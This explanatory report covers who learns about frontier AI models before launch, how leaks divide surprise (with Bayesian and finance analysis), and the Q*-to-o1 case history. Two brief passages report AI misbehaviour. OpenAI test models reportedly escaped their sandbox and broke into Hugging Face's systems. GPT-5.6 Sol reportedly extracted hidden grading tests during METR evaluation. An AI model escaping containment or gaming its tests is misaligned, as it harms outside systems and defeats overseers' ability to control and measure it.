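# How leaks, rumors and insider knowledge spread out the surprise of AI releases

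## Who knows about an AI model before it is launched

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its launch is the day the developer makes it available to customers or the public. By then, engineers at the company have usually worked with the model for weeks or months. A few outsiders have tested it under contract, and reporters may have written about it. The same launch can therefore be no surprise to an engineer, a mild surprise to a trader who followed the rumors, and a shock to a newspaper reader who didn't.

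Whether a release was a surprise can only be judged for a particular knower (a person, group or market), a particular claim about the model and a particular date. This is because surprise depends on the knower's information set, which is everything the knower had learned by that date.

Insiders are people with non-public knowledge of a model. Most are employees of the developer, but some are outside testers or officials whom the company has briefed. Public forecasters publish probabilities based only on public information, either alone or on a platform such as Metaculus, which combines many people's forecasts into one. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, such as a launch before the end of the month. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 70 cents, the price implies a probability of roughly 70 percent. Stock and bond prices also reflect expectations,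 but these are much harder to infer. Traders call news "priced in" when the price already reflects it, so confirmation moves the price little.

Forecasters and investors probably learn at different speeds even when they read the same news. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, use Metaculus forecasts to sort model releases into good and bad news about the pace of AI. They think these forecasts may move more slowly than financial prices because Metaculus is not a betting market.

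### From the training run to the independent tests

The people who train a model are the first to know about it, and they start learning what it can do before training ends. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), a document describing the model's abilities and risks, reports that the company ran automated safety evaluations throughout training. Anthropic saw early signs during training that its model Claude Mythos Preview would be very strong. Its *System Card* (2026) for that model describes a 24-hour safety review, the first review of its kind at the company, held before staff could widely use an early version. This kind of knowledge would be valuable to competitors. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists early word of a new pre-training run, the long first phase of training, among the business secrets that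 disclosure rules might expose.

The developer's staff use the model next. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seem to have had a similar period of internal use. Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to its staff on February 24, 2026, six weeks before it published the system card and gave access to a limited set of partners.

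Some people inside a company know more about an unreleased model than others. OpenAI at first restricted internal use of GPT-6 Astra, which it launched in September 2026, and only later let its staff use the model more broadly as a coding agent, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A company can also be late to learn what its own models have done. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not find out for a week, Fortune (2026) reported.

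The time between building a model and launching it may get longer. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear view on whether laboratories would release models able to do AI research. Half expected laboratories to keep them internal, and only a fifth expected a public release, though these are predictions from a small group. Participants also named pressures against secrecy, including the need to earn money, insiders who leak milestones, and a culture of boasting.

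Outside testing usually starts in the last weeks before a launch. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, had a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before its release in February 2025. OpenAI gave it an earlier checkpoint (a saved state of the model from partway through development) and some of the company's own test results. METR's quick experiments placed the model between two older ones, GPT-4o and o1, which agreed with OpenAI's results. METR therefore probably learned little about the model's general level of ability from the launch.

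Governments have also had early access to models. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its full release on December 5, 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that in the US institute's tests, o1 solved 45 percent of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, against 35 percent for the best comparison model, and otherwise performed about as well as its rivals on most measures. Experts from the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and other US agencies helped with the tests, so people outside the two institutes also knew about the model before launch. OpenAI received the findings before the release, and the public got a summary on December 18.

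*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation by miclchen, lists dates for several other models. An AI model collected the dates from developers' and testers' documents, and miclchen only spot-checked them, so individual dates could be wrong.

| Model | Outside tester | First access | Launch | Days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | METR | September 3, 2024 | September 12, 2024 | 9 |
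| GPT-4.5 | METR | February 20, 2025 | February 27, 2025 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | METR | July 10, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK institute | September 22, 2025 | September 29, 2025 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK institute | November 13, 2025 | November 24, 2025 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | January 24, 2026 | February 5, 2026 | 12 |

The last column shows how long before launch a tester could first have learned something about the model. Testers had less time than that to test it. The UK institute had only three working days with Opus 4.6. Companies don't always disclose these dates, so the typical head start is unknown. Some access is also unrelated to a launch. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time, whether or not they planned to release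 them.

Contracts keep most of this knowledge from spreading. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR (2026) understood that review as a check for confidential material and changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information. What a tester learns may therefore reach forecasters days later, or never.

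Some people who aren't safety testers also get early access to models. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, was able to use Google's Gemini Advanced before its release.

Press reports and teasers often come next. A leak is information about an unreleased model that becomes public without the developer deciding to publish it. In a staged announcement, the developer releases information in steps, such as a teaser, then a preview of test scores, then the launch. A news story labeled "exclusive" can be either one. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) carried that label on August 7, 2026, but OpenAI had given Axios the story and posted its own statement the same day, so it was the first step of a staged announcement, nearly four weeks before launch. The distinction matters when judging a report because the developer chooses what a staged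 announcement reveals and when, while a leaked document may show things the company would rather have kept quiet, or may be fake.

The general public learns most of this at launch. Lawrence Chan (2025), in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, complained that laboratories develop models in secret and announce them only on release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also says that the public learns a model's abilities at deployment or shortly after. Both date from early 2025, and Astra shows that a developer can also talk publicly about a model weeks before launch when it has a reason to.

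Insiders also keep learning about a model after its launch. Independent results can take months. The METR paper *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's evaluations and dates the report on GPT-4o to August 7, 2024, almost three months after the model launched on May 13. The list includes models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR evaluated with no company involvement and no head start on the public. Developers also correct their own results. On September 22, 2026, nineteen days after Astra's launch, OpenAI revised the model's published scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions. It had set up the earlier runs wrongly, so its own staff had the wrong scores at launch.

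### Existence, method, performance and date

"Knowing about" a model before launch can mean knowing that it exists, how it works, how good it is, or when it will launch. These facts can become public in any order and months apart.

Astra is a convenient case because the dates are on record. Anyone who read the news on August 7 knew that OpenAI had a model called Astra and had a strong hint about its performance. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the company's "critical" level. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had reached this conclusion only the night before, so the public learned of it less than a day after the company's leadership did.

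The launch date was less clear. The same announcement said that OpenAI was slowing the release to add safety tests. After reading it on August 7, a sensible reader would have raised their estimate of Astra's abilities and expected a later launch. OpenAI did not say the launch was near until the week it happened. It gave some details of the training method on launch day, September 3, when it described its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 chips, and said that other models had played a significant role in supervising the training. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organizations got the model first and that paying ChatGPT users were to get it "in the coming days." Two people betting on different launch dates could therefore both have claimed to be right, unless the bet specified whose access counted.

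The public can learn about a model that is never launched. Fortune reported that a second OpenAI model, which the company never publicly named, had played a key role in the Hugging Face break-in, and that OpenAI had since deactivated it. Readers learned something alarming about what the model could do, even though it was never going to be released. News of a research method can also come out long before a launch, as with the 2023 reports about an OpenAI research effort called Q*.

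Performance is the hardest of the four to know early, and even an insider with access to the model can still be very uncertain about it. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, including its raw reasoning, and tried to measure its time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The model cheated unusually often, for example by extracting the hidden tests that would grade its work. Counting those attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, beyond what the test can reliably measure. METR trusted neither number. It judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, based partly on scores OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend, which any forecaster could have used.

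### What a person may expect of a coming report

The rest of this report relies on a rule from probability theory, that a person cannot rationally expect future evidence to move their belief in a particular direction on average. If a forecaster is sure that next week's leak will make her more confident that a new model is strong, she already has reason to be more confident today. She can expect the leak to change her belief, but the possible rises and falls, each weighted by its probability, must balance. If she is already fairly sure that the model is strong, her confidence will probably rise a little, but she must allow for a less likely and much larger fall. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). Statisticians call it the law of iterated expectations, and Andrews and Farboodi rely on it to interpret changes in bond prices as changes in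 investors' beliefs.

*Predictable updating about AI risk* (Joe Carlsmith, 2023) describes a familiar pattern in which people try a new model such as GPT-4, and many who had not worried about AI become much more worried. That is reasonable if they did not expect AI to improve so soon. But if they did expect it, and could have guessed how they would feel after trying the next model, they should have been more worried beforehand.

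A belief that rises slowly can still be sound. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* argues against telling people whose beliefs drift steadily to jump straight to the endpoint. Suppose a reader thinks a rumored model is real. A denial from the company would sharply lower her confidence, and each week without one makes a denial a little less likely, so her confidence should rise slowly. Silence can also lower confidence that a launch is close. A forecaster who would treat a teaser as evidence of an imminent launch has to treat each quiet week as slight evidence against one.

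## How a leak divides surprise, and why each knower has a different share

Suppose a laboratory may launch a strong new model at the end of the month, where "strong" means it sets a record on a named benchmark. A woman who follows the technology press gives this a probability of 0.10. If the model is real, she thinks a leak about it will appear before the launch with probability 0.8. If there is no such model, she gives a leak a probability of 0.1, because people make things up and reporters sometimes misread their sources. With these hypothetical numbers, we can follow the surprise from one date to the next.

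A leak appears if either the model is real and word of it gets out, which has probability 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08, or there is no model and the leak is false, which has probability 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.09. The total probability of a leak is 0.17, so after seeing one she should believe in the model with probability 0.08 / 0.17, or about 0.47. A leak is eight times as probable if the model is real as if it isn't (a likelihood ratio of 8), but she started at odds of nine to one against the model, so the leak only brings her to nine to eight against.

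The probability of silence is 0.83, and a real model accounts for only 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02 of that, so a quiet month should lower her belief to 0.02 / 0.83, or 0.024. The average of her two possible beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, equals her original 0.10, as the rule about expected evidence requires.

### Surprise at launch, in bits

Surprisal measures the surprise of an outcome as minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the knower gave it. An outcome with probability one half carries one bit of surprise, an outcome with probability one quarter carries two, and each further halving adds another bit. If the strong model does launch, the surprise depends on what each person believed the evening before:

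| Knower on the eve of launch | Probability | Surprisal at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Has heard nothing and was not looking | 0.10 | 3.32 bits |
| Saw the leak | 0.47 | 1.09 bits |
| Watched for a leak and saw none | 0.024 | 5.38 bits |
| Insider | 0.95 | 0.07 bits |

The woman who saw the leak got 2.23 of the original 3.32 bits of surprise that day and had 1.09 left for launch day. These two shares always add up to 3.32 when the model turns out to be real, because her probability after the leak cancels out. If she sees no leak, the quiet month adds 2.05 bits to the remaining surprise, and she gets 5.38 bits at launch.

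This counts only the surprise about the model. The leak itself had a probability of 0.17, so its appearance carries another 2.56 bits. Adding the 1.09 bits at launch gives 3.64 bits, slightly more than 3.32. The extra 0.32 bits are the surprise that a real model leaked, since one in five real models would not have.

The table also shows that a person who follows the news closely can be more surprised than a person who ignores it. When a real model stays secret, as one in five does, the attentive reader's surprise at launch is 5.38 bits, against 3.32 for someone who never looked. Following the news still reduces surprise on average. Over all the cases where the model is real, the attentive reader's surprise averages 0.8 × 1.09 + 0.2 × 5.38, or 1.95 bits.

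The insider needs much stronger evidence than a leak. To go from 0.10 to 0.95, she must have seen something 171 times more probable if the model is strong than if it isn't. A few days of using the model might be enough.

### How much a belief should move

Surprisal describes one outcome after it has happened. The reader can also estimate beforehand how much her belief is likely to move in total. One way to measure this movement is to square each change in belief and add the squares, so one jump of 0.4 counts for more than four steps of 0.1.

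Augenblick and Rabin showed in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019) that for anyone who updates correctly, the expected total depends only on the starting belief. If the question eventually gets a definite answer, it is p(1−p), where p is the starting probability, so here it is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. The expected total is the same whether the news comes out all at once, in a leak followed by a launch, or in a hundred small hints.

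The proof uses Augenblick and Rabin's measure of uncertainty, p(1−p), which is largest at one half and zero at certainty. When a belief moves from p to q, the squared movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). The average of q must be p, so this difference averages zero. Expected squared movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty at every step, and once the answer is known, all the original uncertainty has gone.

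In the example, the leak stage accounts for 0.028 of the expected movement and the launch stage for 0.062. The 0.028 includes the possibility that no leak appears. The four ways the month can turn out look very different from one another:

| What happens | Probability | Belief | Total squared movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak, then strong launch | 0.08 | 0.10 → 0.47 → 1 | 0.418 |
| Leak, then no strong launch | 0.09 | 0.10 → 0.47 → 0 | 0.359 |
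| Silence, then strong launch | 0.02 | 0.10 → 0.024 → 1 | 0.958 |
| Silence, then no strong launch | 0.81 | 0.10 → 0.024 → 0 | 0.006 |

The probability-weighted average of the four totals is 0.09, but none of the individual totals equals 0.09. Someone studying a single launch therefore can't use the identity to work out how much surprise must have come earlier. Collecting only the launches that made news would select the rows with large totals.

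The identity holds when the reader averages with her own probabilities, so it describes what really happens only if those probabilities match the world. Suppose she thinks the strong model has a 10 percent chance of being real, but in situations like this one it is real 30 percent of the time. Her squared movement will then average 0.19 with a leak stage and 0.25 without one. The leak lowers the average because it gives her a chance to correct part of her mistake before launch day.

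Augenblick and Rabin applied this test to real people's beliefs, which can fail it. They studied more than three thousand forecasters who gave running probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved about 20 percent more than their growing certainty could justify. Prices for sports events on Betfair, a large betting exchange, nearly fit the rule after Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. Some of the excitement during a period of AI rumors may therefore come from forecasters changing their minds too much, though geopolitics and sport are only rough guides to how people forecast AI.

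For a single forecaster, the test catches only extreme cases. Someone who starts at 0.10 and updates properly has at most a 5 percent chance of a total above 1.64 by the time the answer is known, and the path with the most movement in the table reaches only 0.958. Too little movement is even harder to prove. A belief that climbs from 0.10 to 1 in nine equal steps has a total of only 0.09, against 0.81 for one jump, but the steady climb could be rational if each step had carried a small risk of a large fall. A developer can therefore give its audience a series of small surprises or one big one. *Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) analyzes this choice for mystery novels and political primaries.

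### How much did the leak give away?

How surprise is measured can determine whether a launch was "mostly priced in," as people often say afterward. In the example, the leak raised the reader's probability by 0.37, which is 41 percent of the 0.90 gap between her original estimate and certainty. The same leak removed 2.23 of her 3.32 bits of surprise, or 67 percent.

The two figures differ because bits depend on ratios. Going from 0.10 to 0.47 makes the model almost five times as probable. Going from 0.47 to 1 only about doubles its probability, even though that step is larger in percentage points.

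Which measure to use depends on the purpose. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) calls a measure of information valid if it matches the value of the news to someone with a decision to make. It proves that a measure is valid exactly when it meets three conditions: news never carries a negative amount of information, news that leaves beliefs unchanged carries none, and the order in which a person reads the news doesn't change the total on average. Squared distance meets all three, as does the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which uses logarithms. The plain distance between two probabilities does not, nor does any other measure that behaves like a distance in geometry.

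In the example, with no leak stage, the reader can expect her belief to move 18 percentage points on launch day, counting rises and falls alike. With a leak stage, the expected total is 25 points. She ends up knowing the same thing in both cases, so the extra 7 points come only from splitting the news in two. If each movement is squared before adding, the expected total is 0.09 with or without the leak.

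Percentage points are still the right unit for counting money, as long as falls are subtracted from rises. A trader who paid 10 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the model launches can sell it for about 47 cents after the leak. Her profit is about 37 of the possible 90 cents, so for her the leak's share is about 41 percent.

For someone with a single decision to make, a leak can carry all of the useful news or none of it. Suppose a company will postpone a software purchase if the probability of a strong new model rises above 0.4. A leak that raises the probability past 0.4 but not past 0.6 leads it to postpone, and the launch doesn't change that decision. A more cautious company with a threshold of 0.6 gets no use from the same leak and waits for the launch. Frankel and Kamenica use this kind of choice to show that two similar changes in belief can have very different values, depending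 on whether they cross the point where the person would act differently.

### What a launch-day price move leaves out

Share prices need an extra step because a price combines the probability of an event with its effect on the company. Suppose a software company's shares would be worth $100 if no strong model were coming and $90 once a rival launched one. The full effect of the launch is then a 10 percent drop. If traders give the launch a probability of 0.1, the shares should already trade at $99.

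Now a leak raises the probability to 0.6, which takes stronger evidence than the leak above (a likelihood ratio of 13.5). The price drops $5, to $94, then another $4, to $90, when the model launches. Without the leak, the launch-day drop would have been $9. If the launch never comes, the shares recover $6, so on the day after the leak a trader should expect no change on average.

In general, the launch-day move equals (1−p) times the full effect, where p is the probability just before launch. Finance researchers call this partial anticipation, and *Partially anticipated events* (Malatesta and Thompson, 1985) modeled it for corporate acquisitions. A researcher who knows p can recover the full effect by dividing the observed move by (1−p). Here, a $4 drop divided by 0.4 gives the full $10. A researcher who missed the leak and still used p = 0.1 would divide by 0.9 and get only $4.44.

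Research on mergers is consistent with this. Bennett and Dam (2018), in *Merger Activity, Stock Prices, and Measuring Gains from M&A*, estimate that about 10 percent of a typical American company's share price comes from the chance that someone will buy it. They also found that buyers announced smaller premiums for companies that were more likely to be bought, as the rule predicts. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Real Merger Gains* (2021) describes a model in which the gain before an offer equals the merger's probability times its total benefit. Outside mergers, *When an Event Is Not an Event* cites a finding by Huberman and Schwert that Israeli inflation-linked bonds in the 1970s reflected 85 percent of the news in each consumer price announcement before its release.

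The hard part is finding p. Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2011), in *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies*, suggest reading it from a prediction market. One of their examples includes a misleading leak. At about 3 p.m. on the day of the 2004 US presidential election, leaked exit polls seemed to show John Kerry ahead in many battleground states. George W. Bush's chances on the prediction market InTrade fell by about 30 percentage points, and futures on the S&P 500 share index fell by about 0.7 percent. Dividing the fall in futures by the fall in Bush's chances suggests that shares were worth 2.3 percent more under Bush than under Kerry. That night, as the real results came in, Bush's chances rose by 65 points and the futures by 1.3 percent, which suggests a difference of 2.0 percent. An average over half-hour periods gave 2.1 percent.

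Snowberg and colleagues then asked what a researcher without the prediction market would have found. They combined nine reasonable event windows (the period over which a study measures a price change) with three guesses at Bush's earlier chances. The 27 answers ran from −7.5 percent to 12.8 percent, and only one was 2.1 percent. The choice of window can matter just as much for a launch that follows weeks of leaks. A window that opens after the leaks misses most of the price change, but opening it earlier brings in weeks of unrelated news.

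Shortening the window doesn't solve this. Casini and McCloskey (2024) showed in *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects in High-Frequency Event Studies* that these studies work when the surprise is much larger than everything else moving the price in the window. A leak shrinks the surprise but not the other news. A small leak does little harm if most of the news still comes out at once.

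The simple rule also treats the event as a yes or no. Prabhala (1997), in *Conditional Methods in Event Studies*, modeled an announcement that tells traders both that a company had a decision to make and that what it knew was good enough to go ahead. In his formula, the factor (1−p) shrinks only the part of the price move that comes from learning there was a decision to make. Similarly, traders who are certain that an AI model is coming may still not know how good it is. The rule should use the probability of the claim that matters to the share price, which may be a claim about performance.

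### Why two knowers get different surprises from one launch

Economists who measure surprise have to choose a knower, even when they don't put it that way. Casini and McCloskey describe two common choices. For interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve, the knower is a market, and researchers compare the decision with the price of futures contracts. No one trades a similar contract on the monthly employment report, so researchers use surveys of professional economic forecasters instead. The market and the forecasters might not have been equally surprised by the same news.

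The most obvious source of disagreement about AI launches is that people have different information. The insider in the example may have started with the same prior as the newspaper reader, meaning the same probability before any evidence, and she may reason the same way, but she has used the model. If she could tell the reader what she had seen, and the reader believed her, their disagreement would disappear.

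People can also start from different priors. A skeptic might give the strong model a probability of 0.02 and an enthusiast 0.40. If both read the same leak and agree that its likelihood ratio is 8, the skeptic's probability rises to 0.14 and the enthusiast's to 0.84. At launch, the skeptic gets 2.83 bits of surprise and the enthusiast 0.25. People may also disagree about how reliable leaks are. A reader who thinks a false leak has a probability of 0.4 when there is no model should give the same story a likelihood ratio of only 2. Her probability rises from 0.10 to 0.18, which leaves 2.46 bits of surprise for launch day. Showing these people the leak again won't reduce their disagreement, because they have all seen it.

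People who miss a public leak are still surprised at launch because they weren't following the story, even if the laboratory's secret was already out. Others read the leak but give it the wrong weight. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment, and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. A vague rumor may therefore shift people's expectations too much, and a solid leak too little. If the reader treated her leak as having a likelihood ratio of 3, her probability would rise only to 0.25, leaving 2 bits of surprise for launch day, almost twice as much as she should have.

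Many prediction-market contracts have a deadline, so their prices reflect timing as well as the model's quality. Suppose an insider is 95 percent sure that a model is strong but thinks there is only a 30 percent chance that it will launch before the deadline. To her, a contract that pays $1 for a strong launch by that date is worth less than 29 cents. A stranger who read that price as the chance that the model is strong would be badly misled. Deadlines also complicate research on insider trading. In *ForesightFlow*, Nechepurenko (2026) proposes an "Information Leakage Score," which measures the share of a price move that comes before the public news. The score was first designed for other kinds of contract, but Nechepurenko then found that the documented insider cases on the exchange Polymarket typically involved deadline contracts.

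If a company's shares don't move when a rival launches a strong model, traders may have been almost certain that it was coming, so (1−p) was close to zero. Or they may have been surprised but decided that the launch made no difference to the company's profits. Telling these cases apart requires a separate estimate of p, or a look at how the share price moved when the rumors first appeared.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

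A well-known result seems to conflict with this view. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, then those probabilities must be equal, even if they have seen quite different evidence. If reasonable people can't knowingly disagree about whether a strong model is coming, perhaps there is a single correct amount of surprise.

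Common knowledge requires each person to know the other's probability, to know that the other knows hers, to know that the other knows that she knows, and so on without end. Two people meet this condition if they trust each other and tell each other their probabilities face to face.

The proof averages over all the situations that remain possible given what is common knowledge between the two people. If it is common knowledge that one of them gives the event a probability of 0.6, she must give it 0.6 in every one of those situations, whatever private evidence she would have there. The average probability of the event over the whole set is therefore 0.6. If the other person's probability is also common knowledge, it must equal the average over the same set by the same argument, so it is also 0.6.

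Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree, as Aumann showed with a small example that can be retold about a model. There are four equally likely situations, and the model is strong in situations 1 and 4. An analyst can tell only whether the situation is one of the first two or one of the last two, so either way she puts the probability that the model is strong at one half. A reporter can tell only whether it is situation 4. The true situation is 1, so the reporter rules out only situation 4 and puts the probability at one third. Each can work out the other's number. But the reporter can't rule out situation 3, where the analyst wouldn't know whether the reporter's number was one third or 1. Their probabilities are therefore not common knowledge, and they can go on disagreeing.

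If they talk, their disagreement ends. The reporter announces one third, which rules out situation 4. In situation 3, the analyst would now be certain that the model is weak. She announces one half, so the reporter rules out situation 3 and also moves to one half.

The theorem describes where people end up after openly exchanging opinions, which the insider and the reader haven't done. The insider may have signed a non-disclosure agreement, and the reader may not know she exists. On the eve of launch, the insider can put the probability that the model is strong at 0.95 and the reader at 0.47 without either making a mistake. The next day they agree that the model is strong, but the insider has had 0.07 bits of surprise and the reader 1.09, because surprise depends on what each believed beforehand.

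An insider who reveals her probability may not reveal all she knows. In another of Aumann's examples, two people estimate the chance that a coin of unknown bias will land heads. Each has privately tossed it a few times, and one reports two thirds while the other reports one third. Either number could come from a single toss or from four tosses that split three to one. Neither person can tell how much evidence is behind the other's figure, so it isn't clear at first how far they should move toward each other. Aumann's result implies that if they keep exchanging revised probabilities, they will eventually agree. Someone who reads a single anonymous remark that a model is "95 percent likely" to be a breakthrough has no such exchange, and can't tell whether the figure comes from months of testing or one impressive afternoon.

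Forecasters on Metaculus can see one another's arguments and still give very different probabilities. Different priors would explain this, but they aren't strictly necessary. Lederman notes in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that Aumann's proof depends on further assumptions. It must be common knowledge which prior the people share, that each of them updates by the standard rule, that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it, and that nobody updates on a falsehood. Lederman relaxed each assumption in turn and built examples where people with the same prior openly disagree. The last assumption matters particularly for leaks. If some forecasters may have accepted a forged document as genuine, the others can't be sure how much to trust anyone's probability, even if nobody was fooled.

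### Could one ideal prior settle the matter?

A bolder proposal defines surprise without reference to what any actual person believed. Some philosophers hold that a body of evidence supports exactly one rational attitude to any claim, a view known as the Uniqueness Thesis. In the probabilistic version that Lederman discusses, there is one correct prior, and a fully rational person gets her probabilities by updating it on her evidence. Updating that prior on everything the public knew on the eve of a launch would give a single probability for the launch, and the negative logarithm of that probability would be the launch's objective surprise.

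The proposal would usefully separate people who were surprised because the evidence was thin from those surprised because they hadn't read it or had reasoned badly. Critics who say that a forecaster "should have seen it coming" seem to assume a standard of this kind, and it isn't foolish to want one.

But it would fix only the prior, and someone would still have to specify which evidence to include and on what date. The surprise might be 3.32 bits given the public evidence from before the leak, 1.09 bits given the public evidence a day later, and 0.07 bits given the insider's evidence. If the Uniqueness Thesis is true, surprise for ideally rational people depends only on their evidence. That would narrow the view defended here, since differences of prior and attention would count as errors. Surprise would still vary with the evidence, though, and the thesis doesn't describe how surprised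 actual people were.

There is also no agreed way to calculate the ideal prior. Lederman cites the philosopher Timothy Williamson's "evidential prior", which measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, but notes that Williamson doesn't say people's confidence has to match it. A market price or a forecasting platform's median could stand in for the ideal, but both come from real people with gaps in their knowledge.

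A more modest version uses a range of reasonable priors instead of a single one, so the objective surprise is also a range. If every prior from 0.02 to 0.40 is reasonable in the example, a person who has seen the leak could reasonably have anywhere from 2.83 to 0.25 bits of surprise at launch. The insider's 0.07 bits is below that range because she has other evidence.

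## From Q* to Strawberry to o1, 2023–2024

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI launched o1-preview, the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reporters had been writing about the project behind it for almost ten months, first under the name Q* (pronounced "Q-star") and then as Strawberry. Much of what they wrote turned out to be true, but the most famous detail, a letter warning OpenAI's board of a danger to humanity, may never have existed.

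### Q* and the letter to the board

The earliest possible leak is a mid-September 2023 post by an anonymous account called Jimmy Apples, which claimed that "AGI has been achieved internally." AGI is artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that surpass humans at most economically valuable work. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated the line on Reddit, then edited his comment to say he was only playing with the meme. The post named no project, and taken literally it was false. In July 2024, OpenAI's leaders told staff that their systems were still at the first of five levels on the way to AGI, according to Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI*, which cited Bloomberg.

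Altman gave his own hint on November 16, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in San Francisco. He said that four times in OpenAI's history, most recently "in the last couple weeks," he had been in the room when the company pushed back "the veil of ignorance." The board fired him the next day. The Decoder suggested that Altman and Jimmy Apples might have meant the same advance, although Apples had posted two months before Altman spoke. The remark showed that Altman wanted people to think something important had happened, but a chief executive who is courting investors has reasons to say that whether or not it is true.

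The name Q* became public on November 22, the day after OpenAI agreed to bring Altman back. In *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity, and that the letter was one of several grievances behind the firing. Two anonymous people described the letter, but only one of them said that Q*, given vast computing resources, could solve math problems at the level of a grade-school student. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify the claims about the model.

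The Information, a technology news site, published its own account the same day, covering the model but not the letter. According to The Decoder's summary, the report named Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor as the researchers behind Q*, building on work by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and said a demonstration had been circulating within the company for several weeks. It also described Sutskever's earlier project, GPT-Zero, which aimed to give a language model more time and computing power for each answer. In *Why OpenAI's Breakthrough Isn't a Harbinger for Humanity-Ending AGI*, Palazzolo called The Information's report "a tad more circumspect" than Reuters's.

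Within about a day, The Verge contradicted Reuters. Its report, quoted in Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI 'Breakthrough'*, cited one person familiar with the matter who denied that the board had received a letter about such a breakthrough or that research progress had played a role in the firing. On November 27, Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* also reported that the board never received such a letter. Three days later, The Messenger's *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) reported the same, citing two people familiar with the board's thinking, who added that it wasn't clear anyone had written one.

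These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Researchers could have written a letter that never reached the board. Platformer reported that the board never received any "formal communication" about Q*, which doesn't rule out a conversation. Sutskever, whose work Q* was based on, also sat on the board, so at least one director didn't need a letter to learn about it.

Later explanations of the firing focus on distrust of Altman rather than on the letter. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, wrote that they had not acted out of a desire to slow down OpenAI's work, in a post that readers quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI was precipitated by letter*. In an interview reported by Fortune (2024), she accused Altman of repeated dishonesty. Toner had her own conduct to defend, but the law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode and also attributed it to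 a loss of trust, according to Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*. Nobody has produced the letter, and if it existed, it probably had little to do with the firing.

A reader in November 2023 therefore had to judge separately whether Q* existed, whether someone wrote a letter about it, whether the board received the letter, and whether the letter helped get Altman fired. The fourth claim can't be more probable than the third, because the letter couldn't have influenced the board without reaching it. The denials should have sharply lowered the reader's confidence in both of these claims, but barely changed her belief that Q* existed.

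The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman comments on the no longer secret Q\* project* reports that when a Verge reporter asked Altman about Q*, he called it an "unfortunate leak" and declined to say more. OpenAI refuses to discuss any unreleased work, so a plain "no comment" would have revealed little, but calling it a leak implied that the project was real. Two people familiar with the project also told The Atlantic that the algorithm existed and that OpenAI had applied it to math problems, though they doubted that it was impressive enough to frighten anyone.

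### Strawberry

The next large disclosure was Reuters' *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name 'Strawberry'*, published on July 12, 2024. It reported that Strawberry was formerly Q*, and it drew on an internal document as well as on people, which makes it stronger evidence than the report about the letter. Two people had watched demonstrations earlier that year in which, according to OpenAI staff, Q* answered science and math questions too hard for any model on the market.

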